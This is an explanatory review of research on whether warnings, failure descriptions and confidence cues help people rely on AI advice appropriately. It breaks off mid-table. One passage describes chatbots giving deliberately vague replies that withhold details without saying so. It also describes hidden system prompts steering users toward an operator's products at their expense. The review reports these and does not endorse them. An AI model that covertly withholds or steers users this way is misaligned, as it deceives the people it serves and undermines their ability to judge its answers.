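# Does revealing an AI system's limits make people trust it more appropriately?

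## What does it mean to trust an AI system appropriately?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, draft text and give advice on subjects from skin cancer to investments. All of them have constraints, meaning anything that limits what a system can or will do: the tasks it does badly, its uncertainty about a particular answer, its developer's rules, and the instructions of the company that deploys it. Users can see few of these constraints. People follow AI advice that is wrong and ignore advice that is right, and both mistakes can harm their health or finances. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and economics have studied what happens when somebody reveals a system's constraints, usually out of concern about these mistakes. Learning about a constraint may help people tell good advice from bad, but it may also simply put them off the system or, less obviously,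 reassure them. A company that expects to lose customers by disclosing constraints has a reason to keep quiet.

Judging whether a disclosure helped requires a standard, and "people trusted the system more afterwards" turns out to be a poor one.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Engineers faced this problem in cockpits and factories long before chatbots existed. Later research often draws on *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See that distinguishes trust from reliance. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or submitting a chatbot's answer as one's own.

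People's behaviour towards a system can easily differ from their attitude to it. Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. An operator may trust a controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. People can also rely on something they don't trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best choice available.

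Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not the user. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experiments in economics, Irlenbusch (2026) lists ability, benevolence and integrity as examples of what makes a person or thing trustworthy. In practice, an AI system's trustworthiness is how much a user should rely on it for a given task. The task matters because a chatbot that is excellent at summarising a contract may be very bad at citing case law.

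Lee and See describe cases in which people trusted automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the plane. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Since more trust would have helped in the mills but not on the ship, Lee and See aim for trust that matches what the system can do, which they call calibrated trust. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust.

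They add two properties that discussions of calibration often leave out. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability; a user who trusts a superb system and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. Someone with a single overall opinion of a chatbot may be right about how reliable it is on average and still follow it when its answers are wrong. A disclosure can therefore correct a user's general impression without helping them judge any particular answer.

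### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the two-stage test

Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following an AI system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance.

The obvious way to measure this is to show people a mixture of good and bad advice and count what they accept. The count has a flaw, though. If a person would have answered B anyway and the AI also recommends B, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI at all. Schemmer and colleagues dealt with this by borrowing a design from older research on human advisers. The participant first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then answers again. With each of the three steps either right or wrong there are eight possible sequences. In four of them the AI merely confirms the first answer, and Schemmer and colleagues leave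 those out. The four that remain yield two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance, or the switching ratio: of the times the user was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the user switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance, or the holding ratio: of the times the user was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user held on.

A low switching ratio indicates under-reliance, and a low holding ratio indicates over-reliance. A perfect user would score 1 on both, but Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical goal because some AI errors follow no pattern that anyone could spot.

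Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, applied the test to chatbot advice in a trial of three interventions against over-reliance. They also combined the ratios into a single figure by dividing the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice. A value of 1 means that people follow the chatbot as often when it is wrong as when it is right, so they are not distinguishing good advice from bad.

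The two-stage design has become standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this design. Only about half reported the two ratios. Others used the older measure, which counts users as over-relying if they were wrong alone, received wrong advice and stayed wrong, even though the AI may have had no effect on their answer. Figures for "over-reliance" from different experiments may therefore measure different things.

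Two-stage experiments, in which people answer alone before seeing the AI's advice, also change how people use that advice. Participants have already worked through the question and may be anchored on their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues cite earlier evidence that answering alone first reduces over-reliance. Many people ask a chatbot before forming any view of their own, so these experiments probably understate how readily they accept a wrong answer.

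### A hundred questions

Lowering people's trust in an AI system doesn't necessarily make that trust more appropriate. Suppose an AI system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user working alone would get 60% of any set of them right.

A user who always follows the AI scores 80.

A second user reads a general warning that the system can make mistakes. The warning makes this user cautious but doesn't indicate where mistakes are likely, so the user follows the AI on a random half of the questions and works alone on the rest. The user gets 40 correct answers by following the AI and 30 by working alone, for a total of 70.

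A third user receives a specific disclosure, which identifies the tasks, cases or answers where the AI is likely to be wrong. The AI gets 72 of 75 questions right in one area but only 8 of 25 in the other. This user follows the AI in the first area and works alone in the second, getting 72 + 15 = 87 questions right.

| User | Questions on which the user follows the AI | Correct answers | Switching ratio | Holding ratio |
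|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100 | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| After a general warning | 50 | 70 | 50% | 50% |
| After a specific disclosure | 75 | 87 | 90% | 85% |

The ratios in the last row are calculated from the two areas. The third user follows the AI on 72 (90%) of the 80 questions it gets right and does not follow it on 17 (85%) of the 20 it gets wrong. On Bo and colleagues' combined measure, the first two users each score 1 and the third scores 6.

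Both warned users depend on the system less than the first user does, and both would presumably report less trust, but only the third trusts it more appropriately. The second has exchanged one kind of error for another and gets 10 fewer answers right than the first. That loss depends on the AI being better than the user overall. If the AI had been right on only 40 questions, following it on a random half would have scored 50, compared with 40 for always following it and 60 for ignoring it.

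Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They separate the loss from following an AI too much or too little from the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. Their calculation considers only cases where the user and the AI disagree, but a rough version works on all questions. Had the second user followed the AI on 50 questions all drawn from its strong area, the score would have been 48 + 30 = 78. So of the 17 fewer questions the second user got right than the third, 8 come from following the AI on the wrong questions and 9 from following it too seldom. A warning can change how often people follow a system, but to choose better when to follow it, they need a way to tell one case from another.

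Guo and colleagues also object to the usual case-by-case definition of appropriate reliance, and the example supports their objection. The third user follows the AI to three wrong answers in its strong area. Under the usual definition, any of these that the user would have got right alone counts as over-reliance. But the AI is right 96% of the time in that area, so following it was the right decision, and 87 is the best score possible for someone who knows only which area a question belongs to. Their alternative compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. That seems fairer for judging a disclosure, because users aren't penalized for errors they couldn't have avoided using what they were told. The two ratios are still easier to compute and far more common.

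### What a questionnaire leaves out

The simplest way to study trust is to ask people about it. Schemmer and colleagues had participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale, and many experiments do something similar. But Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) point out in the introduction to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), a study of skin-lesion diagnosis, that calibration is a relation between a person's trust and a system's capability. A rating measures only the person's trust, so the second and third users above could give identical ratings.

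An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows that trust ratings can miss changes in how people use advice. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system. Half the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. Average trust was almost the same with the highlighted words (4.40) as without them (4.45). However, the switching ratio rose from 29.6% to 38.9% with highlighting, while the holding ratio barely moved, from 71.9% to 69.5%. The rise only just reached statistical significance, so it is modest evidence for that kind of explanation. It is better evidence of the limits of questionnaires, because anyone who had collected only the ratings would have concluded that the highlighting did nothing. Schemmer and colleagues also found that participants with higher trust switched more often when the AI was right and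 held on less often when it was wrong. These effects were small, but they are consistent with trust making people more willing to follow advice in general.

Ratings do not predict reliance especially well either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire scores correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to take an AI's recommendation, which leaves more than four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The students interviewed in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were openly sceptical of AI, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less, partly because of the social barriers to approaching them.

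People who tend to trust automation don't necessarily miss more of its failures. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

Questionnaires can still be useful. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of AI, scores on a standard 12-item trust scale and a three-item short version both change when experimenters change how trustworthy a system is. Researchers can learn something about calibration by varying a system's quality and checking whether ratings follow. If ratings fall by a point after a disclosure, however, researchers need to compare the fall with the system's accuracy to learn anything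 about calibration. Behaviour must also be compared with accuracy, because, as Irlenbusch notes, the fact that people use or accept an AI system cannot by itself establish calibration.

Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They argue that calibrated trust presupposes that someone knows the right answer and that the question stays fixed. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks an AI system which path to take. It correctly recommends the shorter one. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter when the storm breaks, slips and suffers a head injury. The recommendation deserved trust, but the hiker might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, an option that never came up in the exchange. Benk and Sokol accept calibration as a goal for well-defined problems and object to its use everywhere else. Their objection limits where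 the experiments' findings apply, since nobody can compute a switching ratio for the question of whether to leave one's job. It does not affect the findings for the many uses where an answer eventually proves right or wrong, such as facts, sums and diagnoses that a later test confirms.

### What can come to light, and through whom

Using an AI system may not be enough to show people its limits. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. Without telling participants, the researchers had set the chatbot to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned after each conversation whether their answer was correct, they followed the always-right chatbot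 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the always-right one (38%). Participants relied heavily on the chatbot at first, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of its errors. Outside a laboratory, that evidence often comes late or never, so someone has to tell users about a system's limits in another way.

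Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the system does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). The limits that people can reveal about an AI system fit these categories fairly well.

Three kinds of limit concern performance: weaknesses, uncertainty and past failures. A weakness is a kind of task or input on which the system tends to fail. Developers may describe weaknesses in an introduction for new users or in a model card, a document setting out what a model is for, how they tested it and where it falls short. Uncertainty concerns a single answer, and a system can express it as a percentage, a hedged phrase or a coloured highlight. This helps only if it is accurate, so answers marked "90% sure" should be right nine times in ten. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*,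 a study of the models behind chatbots, warn that without well-calibrated confidence people may trust faulty answers or doubt good ones. They also mention the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which is a general warning and does not show how uncertain any particular answer is. A record of past failures may point to a lasting weakness or to a fault that the developer has since repaired.

Rules about what a system may answer belong mostly to process. A chatbot may be able to answer a question but hold back because its developer has ruled the subject out. It can respond with a refusal, which openly declines, or with partial compliance, a deliberately vague reply that withholds the details without saying so. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that a rule applies, but may mistake a vague reply for the limit of the system's knowledge.

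Purpose is the hardest to see from outside. The company that deploys a chatbot usually gives it instructions, called a system prompt, that users do not normally see and that may serve the company at their expense. Schemmer and colleagues describe a similar problem with a human financial adviser, who steers clients towards whatever earns the largest bonus and prefers that they cannot tell good advice from bad. Accuracy scores may not reveal this problem, since a shopping assistant might describe every product correctly but recommend only the ones its operator wants to sell. Lee and See draw on research into close relationships to argue that trust based on understanding motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. This suggests that learning about a hidden purpose may affect users differently from learning about an error rate.

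An AI system may state one of its limits in its replies, its maker or operator may publish that limit, or an outsider (a researcher, a journalist, a regulator, a curious user) may uncover it after the company kept it hidden, which is called third-party exposure. The source matters partly because incentives differ. A company that volunteers bad news risks a disclosure penalty, a loss of trust, sales or standing for revealing something unfavourable, whereas a journalist who breaks the same news may gain from it. A chatbot's statement about its own limits can also be wrong in the same ways as the answers it qualifies, because the same model produces both.

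## Do general warnings change how people rely on AI?

Most people who use chatbots have seen a warning about the chatbots' limits. ChatGPT displays "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." and other chatbots have similar notices.

Several things have to happen before a general warning like this prevents a mistake. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on false chatbot answers, distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, which may not reveal the error. People can doubt an answer and still rely on it, or reject it without checking it.

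All 18 studies that the reviewers tabulate examine reliance, but six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. So when a warning doesn't change reliance, researchers often can't tell why. Users may have ignored the warning, doubted the AI's answer without checking it, or checked it and missed the error.

### A disclaimer and two rivals

In a study published in 2025, Bo and colleagues compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate interventions. They gave each of 400 online workers in the United States two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They also asked each person to estimate from photographs how many chickpeas were in one jar and how many jellybeans were in another. Participants answered alone, read pre-generated AI advice, and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the most advanced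 model available at the time, and the researchers made good and bad advice equally common.

A control group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer at the end, beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw it with red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. The last group saw an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning without the conclusion, so they had to work out GPT-4o's recommendation themselves.

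The table gives the switching ratio (how often people followed good advice), the holding ratio (how often they resisted bad advice) and the combined measure, on which 1 means people did not distinguish good advice from bad. Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the control group.

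| Task and group | Switching ratio | Holding ratio | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: control | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Logic: disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62* |
| Logic: highlighting | 52% | 62%* | 1.35 |
| Logic: implicit answer | 58% | 63%* | 1.54 |
| Jars: control | 80% | 39% | 1.32 |
| Jars: disclaimer | 74% | 47% | 1.38 |
| Jars: highlighting | 80% | 42% | 1.37 |
| Jars: implicit answer | 45% | 55%* | 1.01 |

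On the logic questions, highlighting and implicit answers made people better at resisting bad advice, but people also followed good advice less often, though neither drop was statistically significant on its own. Only the disclaimer moved both ratios in the right direction, and only it significantly improved the combined measure (p = 0.04).

This result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The rise in the holding ratio was borderline (p = 0.05), and the rise in the switching ratio could easily be chance (p = 0.2). Bo and colleagues also tested the combined measure twelve times, for three interventions on the logic task and at three cut-offs on the jars, so one result at p = 0.04 is not very surprising. No intervention significantly changed how many logic questions people finally got right. Participants scored 36% alone and 46% after advice. They would have scored 62% if they had always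 chosen correctly between their own answer and GPT-4o's.

In the jar task, no intervention improved the combined measure at any cut-off. When Bo and colleagues counted only near-total adoption of the advice as reliance, the disclaimer raised the holding ratio from 68% to 79% but lowered the switching ratio from 47% to 39%. The implicit answer lowered the switching ratio more, from 91% to 67% when any movement towards the advice counted, perhaps because many people didn't think the extra arithmetic was worth the effort.

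Participants also rated their confidence before and after the advice. Ideally, their confidence would rise less after a bad decision about whether to follow the advice than after a good one. On the logic questions, it rose more after bad decisions, across all four groups combined (p = 0.02). The disclaimer helped somewhat on these questions. Among people who followed the advice, only the disclaimer group gained significantly less confidence when the advice was bad (p = 0.04). This benefit did not appear on the jars. People who become more confident after a mistake have little reason to check their answer, so misplaced confidence could undermine a disclaimer that mainly tells them to check.

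### Why people also reject good advice

A general warning tends to lower reliance on right and wrong answers alike because it doesn't tell users which are which, as in the earlier 100-question example. To rely on the AI more selectively, users have to respond to the warning by checking each answer, and they have to be able to spot the wrong ones. Careful rereading can expose a bad argument in a logic question, but someone looking at a photograph of a jar has little to check an estimate against. That may be why the disclaimer worked better on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues offer the related explanation that the disclaimer added just enough friction on those questions to interrupt a habit of accepting advice.

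*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested the effect of directly asking people to be sceptical of AI advice. In four small experiments with 131 people in total, participants either sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to infer or told real photographs from AI-generated fakes. They did this first alone and then, on a later day, with advice from a simulated AI. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell steadily to 45%, and then recovered.

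All participants learned that the AI was good but could err. Half also read that human intuition was a useful guide to its errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. Peters and Scharlau conclude that this instruction worsened performance, but their figures support a weaker claim. They measured performance with d′, a statistic for how well someone tells two categories apart, where 0 means guessing. The AI's advice improved d′ by 0.85 in the group told to be cautious and by 0.89 in the other, and the margins of uncertainty overlap. One of the four experiments pointed towards a benefit from the instruction.

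The instruction had little effect, and the two groups accepted similar shares of the advice, 77% and 78%. Its more detectable effect was to reduce the benefit of good advice. When the advice was right, the sceptical group gained 0.13 less from it than the other group. When the advice was wrong, the sceptical group was harmed 0.07 less, but the true difference may be zero.

Participants who reported more trust benefited more from correct advice (a correlation of 0.38) and were harmed more by wrong advice (0.39). Schemmer and colleagues found the same pattern with hotel reviews. Correlations can't establish cause, but if trust does make people more willing to take advice of either kind, a general warning that lowers trust should reduce both the benefit and the harm.

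### Copying an AI system's mistakes

Warnings have worked better in some experiments. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to play clinicians and classify tissue samples as diseased or healthy by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI suggested a label for each of 60 samples. It labelled 50 correctly and mislabelled the other ten, which all had the same mixture of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

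In an experiment with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. While they had the AI's help, the first group misclassified 13% of the samples on which the AI was always wrong, the second 20%, and the third 29%. Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should stress the risk of error rather than accuracy, but the two groups that received a figure did not differ significantly. The only clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group without a figure, and it appeared in the second half of the assisted phase.

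The group without a figure also estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, but still copied the most mistakes. They apparently had a fairly good idea of how often the AI was wrong but did not apply it to the samples in front of them. This fits well with Lee and See's distinction between overall trust and trust in a particular function.

Vicente and Matute then replaced the figure with a general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. Among 198 people recruited online, those who read the warning misclassified about 17% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, while those who didn't misclassified about 30%. So far, this is good evidence that a general warning helps people avoid repeating an AI's errors.

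A third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group that worked without the AI. This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants misclassified 32% of the critical samples and unwarned participants 35%. Both groups did much worse than the group without the AI, which misclassified only 4%.

After the AI was switched off, error rates were 15% in the warned group, 24% in the unwarned group and 6% in the group that had never had its help. Vicente and Matute infer that the warning stopped people from carrying the AI's bias into later decisions, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the unassisted group. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence that the warning gave lasting protection is weak.

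This task also makes it hard to see the main harm of a general warning, which is that people may reject good advice. People working alone classified most samples correctly, so anyone who ignored good advice would usually have got the right answer anyway. On the LSAT questions, people working alone were right only 36% of the time, so rejecting good advice was much more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

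### More doubt, same decisions

ChatGPT's own warning has had little effect in experiments. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students read an argument for the other, presented as ChatGPT's. Half the students also saw the standard warning, prominently displayed. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

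These students already relied little on the AI's advice, giving it about half the weight that people typically gave advisers in earlier research. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already too low for a warning to reduce it further. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with the warning halving the odds of students changing their diagnosis or more than doubling them. Because both diagnoses were defensible, the experiment can show whether students deferred to the AI but not whether they deferred appropriately. The warning may have prompted some thought. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others (p = 0.059).

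*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) measured general trust in AI-generated information separately from the influence of a particular text. The researchers used ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, to write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They then asked 603 American adults how far they agreed with claims related to the article. The article influenced readers about as much when ChatGPT's standard disclaimer followed it as when there was no disclaimer. The disclaimer also did not significantly change readers' trust in AI-generated information.

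Some participants first read a longer warning, 174 words on how AI systems absorb human biases and produce false claims. They trusted AI-generated information less afterward, but the article still influenced them about as much as it influenced everyone else. In a second experiment with 620 people, an even longer warning also lowered trust but did not significantly reduce the article's influence (p = 0.071). Spearing and colleagues suspect that readers became more doubtful but did not know enough economics to find the article's flaws.

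In the same experiment, a 77-word correction after the article did reduce its influence. It told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. When Spearing and colleagues compared the correction directly with the general warning, it was not significantly better. But readers who received both agreed with the claims about as little as people who had never read the article. A general warning may therefore be useful mainly when people also learn what is wrong.

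Warnings might also lead people to check answers they don't immediately reject. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues tested this with 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over between May and September 2025. Participants saw screenshots of a chatbot answering questions about travel and poor sleep, but couldn't interact with it. The researchers did not name an AI model. Half of the participants saw extra cues under each answer: a note that it might be incomplete, advice to check authoritative sources, and generic labels such as "authoritative source A".

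The cues raised people's stated intention to check the answers from 4.41 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale, a moderate effect, but hardly changed their intention to rely on them. Of the participants who saw the cues, 42% opened a panel of source information when given the chance, compared with 27% of the others. This gap was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the groups (p = 0.07). Opening the panel also doesn't show that someone would find an error, and the study couldn't test this because the answers contained no errors.

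Yu and colleagues report that "trust calibration" improved, but their index is intention to rely minus intention to check. Because the index does not include accuracy, it cannot show whether trust fitted the system better. The trial is reasonable evidence that cues can make older adults more inclined to check, but it can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the source labels.

### How repetition may wear a warning out

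Most of this evidence comes from brief encounters. Half of Bo and colleagues' participants finished in under ten minutes, whereas a regular chatbot user may see the same notice every day for years. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to become less effective through alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded. This is more likely with an accurate system. If 95 of 100 answers are right, a notice on every answer will seem unnecessary 95 times. Bo and colleagues did not follow anyone over time, so the effect of alarm fatigue on disclaimers remains a hypothesis.

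They suggest that fixed disclaimers suit new users and tools that people open only occasionally, such as a tutoring chatbot. For regular users, they propose varying the wording or showing the warning only when errors are especially likely. The second option is no longer a general warning, because users can infer from it that a particular answer is more likely to be wrong.

The effect of a warning that appears only once may fade. Peters and Scharlau's participants read the sceptical instruction once, at the start. In an earlier experiment with students using a chatbot tutor, a disclaimer that stayed on display throughout did reduce over-reliance, and Peters and Scharlau suggest that continuous display may work better. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, participants copied more of the AI's mistakes in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first, even in the group that had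 read the warning. They may have been forgetting the warning, or growing used to an AI that was usually right.

Participants' familiarity with warnings may already affect the comparisons in these experiments. About half of Bo and colleagues' participants used chatbots at least weekly, so many in the control group had probably seen a similar warning before. If so, the experiment measured the effect of one more reminder, and telling people for the first time that AI makes mistakes could have a larger effect.

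Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organisation that posts a disclaimer usually also markets the same system, and that presenting a tool as reliable or already vetted can suppress the doubt the disclaimer is meant to raise.

### When a general warning is worth having

Blanchard and colleagues judge general warnings to be among the easiest interventions to deploy, but also among those with the weakest and most mixed effects. A weak intervention can still be worthwhile if it has few drawbacks, and a fixed warning requires no change to the model and takes seconds to read. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who saw such a warning did not rate the advice as significantly less accurate, although they did find it less helpful. Yu and colleagues found no loss of readability or comprehension from their cues.

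Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods* makes a similar argument about scale. In the studies it covers, brief explanations, reminders that AI makes errors and prompts to think about accuracy lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, which could matter on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. But a fall in the credibility of false claims doesn't show whether readers also came to doubt true ones, and Spearing and colleagues' results suggest that changes in general trust may not carry over to particular claims.

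The case is stronger where following bad advice does more harm than missing good advice. Solan (2026), in a news report on a randomized trial in *npj Digital Medicine*, writes that misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the diagnostic accuracy of junior medical students, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Students in that position would lose little by ignoring the AI.

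More experienced doctors are vulnerable too. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians could consult GPT-4o on six fictitious cases. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped, but it gives little reason to expect a one-sentence warning to be enough. Students have a different reason for caution, because they may still fail to learn when they rely on correct answers. Bo and colleagues add that avoiding under-reliance may become the priority as AI overtakes human ability.

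Their jar results can be used to estimate roughly how the disclaimer's usefulness depends on the AI's accuracy. With the disclaimer, people followed good advice 6 percentage points less often and bad advice 8 points less often. Neither change was statistically significant, but suppose that both are real and would be the same for other systems. Over 100 disagreements between user and AI, with the AI right in half, the disclaimer would prevent four mistakes and make people miss three useful corrections. If the AI were right in 90, the disclaimer would prevent about one mistake and make people miss about five corrections. For the warning to be worthwhile, each mistake would then have to do nearly seven times as much harm as a missed correction. Mistakes could be that harmful when the advice is about drug doses, but probably not when it is about restaurants.

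## Does it help to say where a system fails or how sure it is?

Unlike a general warning, a specific disclosure points to the answers that are likely to be wrong. It can describe the kinds of cases a system gets wrong, or it can say how sure the system is of a single answer, using a percentage or words such as "I'm not sure". The disclosure in the earlier 100-question example was unusually good, since it covered 17 of the AI's 20 mistakes and only 8 of its 80 correct answers. Real disclosures are worse at separating mistakes from correct answers, and they can do harm when they separate them poorly.

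### How informative a disclosure has to be

Suppose an AI system answers a share *a* of questions correctly and a user working alone gets a share *h* right. A disclosure flags a share *s* of the AI's wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. The user works alone on the flagged questions and follows the AI on the rest. Compared with always following the AI, the user gains *h*(1 − *a*)*s* by avoiding some of its mistakes and loses (1 − *h*)*af* by giving up some of its correct answers. The disclosure therefore improves the user's score only if

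*s* / *f* > [(1 − *h*) / *h*] × [*a* / (1 − *a*)]

The left-hand side is how many times more likely a flag is to appear on a wrong answer than on a right one. For a general warning, it is 1 because the warning applies equally to every answer. In the example (*a* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.6), the right-hand side is about 2.7.

A flag can therefore be informative and still make the user worse off. For example, a flag might mark 12 of the AI's 20 wrong answers and 24 of its 80 right ones, making it twice as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a right one. The AI is still right on 24 of the 36 flagged questions. If the user answers those 36 alone instead of accepting the AI's answers, they get about 22 right, and their total falls from 80 to about 78.

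The inequality means that ignoring the AI helps only where it is less accurate than the user. The more accurate the AI, the more precise the flags must be. If it were right on 95 of 100 questions, a flag would have to be nearly 13 times as likely to fall on a wrong answer as on a right one. If the user is more accurate than the AI overall, even randomly placed flags help. In several of the experiments below, the AI was less accurate than people working without it.

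The calculation assumes that the user does equally well on flagged and unflagged questions. Flags are less useful if people struggle with the same questions as the AI, as they often do, and more useful if they can look up the answer.

### Descriptions of where a system fails

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested short descriptions of how accurate an AI is on a particular type of case. In the study, 225 online workers in the United States each judged 30 items from one of three tasks: telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, labelling satellite images, or identifying birds. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw a description whenever an item belonged to one of two groups that the AI handled badly.

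The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items in one difficult group, and one of five in the other. For reviews, the difficult groups were very short reviews and those with more than three exclamation marks. For birds, they were two species of wren and two species of woodpecker. A typical description was "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

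On the reviews and, narrowly, on the birds (p = 0.048), people who saw the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone. On the satellite images, where people working alone already scored about 90%, the groups did not differ significantly. In all three tasks, people who saw the descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's answers. Blanchard and colleagues overstate the result when they cite the experiment as evidence of better error-checking and more appropriate reliance in all three domains. But with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

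The best evidence that the descriptions help comes from the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers identified the birds less accurately than people working alone. Those who also saw the description did significantly better than those who saw only the answers, so the description prevented much of the harm from the AI's mistakes.

On the reviews, the descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy in either difficult group, although they contained enough information to do so. A review is either genuine or fake, so if an AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite verdict is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's verdict in both difficult groups and followed it everywhere else would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 73%, and even the participants who saw the descriptions averaged less than that.

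Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. The bird descriptions were easier to use because they named two species the AI tended to confuse, which suggested an alternative answer. Practice may also help. On the reviews, participants with descriptions started at about the same accuracy as those who saw only the AI's answers, then improved by roughly 0.6 percentage points per item.

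Cabrera and colleagues expected the descriptions to increase trust, but trust ratings did not change significantly. They also suggest that people relied more on the AI for ordinary items once they knew where it tended to fail. This is plausible, but they do not report a significant difference on those items between people who saw the descriptions and people who saw only the AI's answers.

A developer may know that a model confuses two woodpeckers but be unable to fix it easily. Cabrera and colleagues say that fixing one fault in a modern AI system can create others, and that the necessary training data may be expensive or hard to find. Descriptions can help users in the meantime, but developers have to revise them whenever the model changes.

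Someone also has to find a system's weaknesses before users can be told about them. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) automated this step. They trained a model on census data to predict whether people in California earned more than $80,000. They then trained a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to predict when the first model would be wrong. The tree was right only 66% of the time. Its branches divided people into groups, so the researchers could show the model's accuracy for "similar individuals" beside each prediction.

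In the experiment, 272 American adults each made 40 income predictions. A control group worked alone and scored 78.0% on average. The other participants saw the AI's predictions, which were right 80% of the time, with varying amounts of information:

| Information shown with each prediction | Average score |
|---|---|
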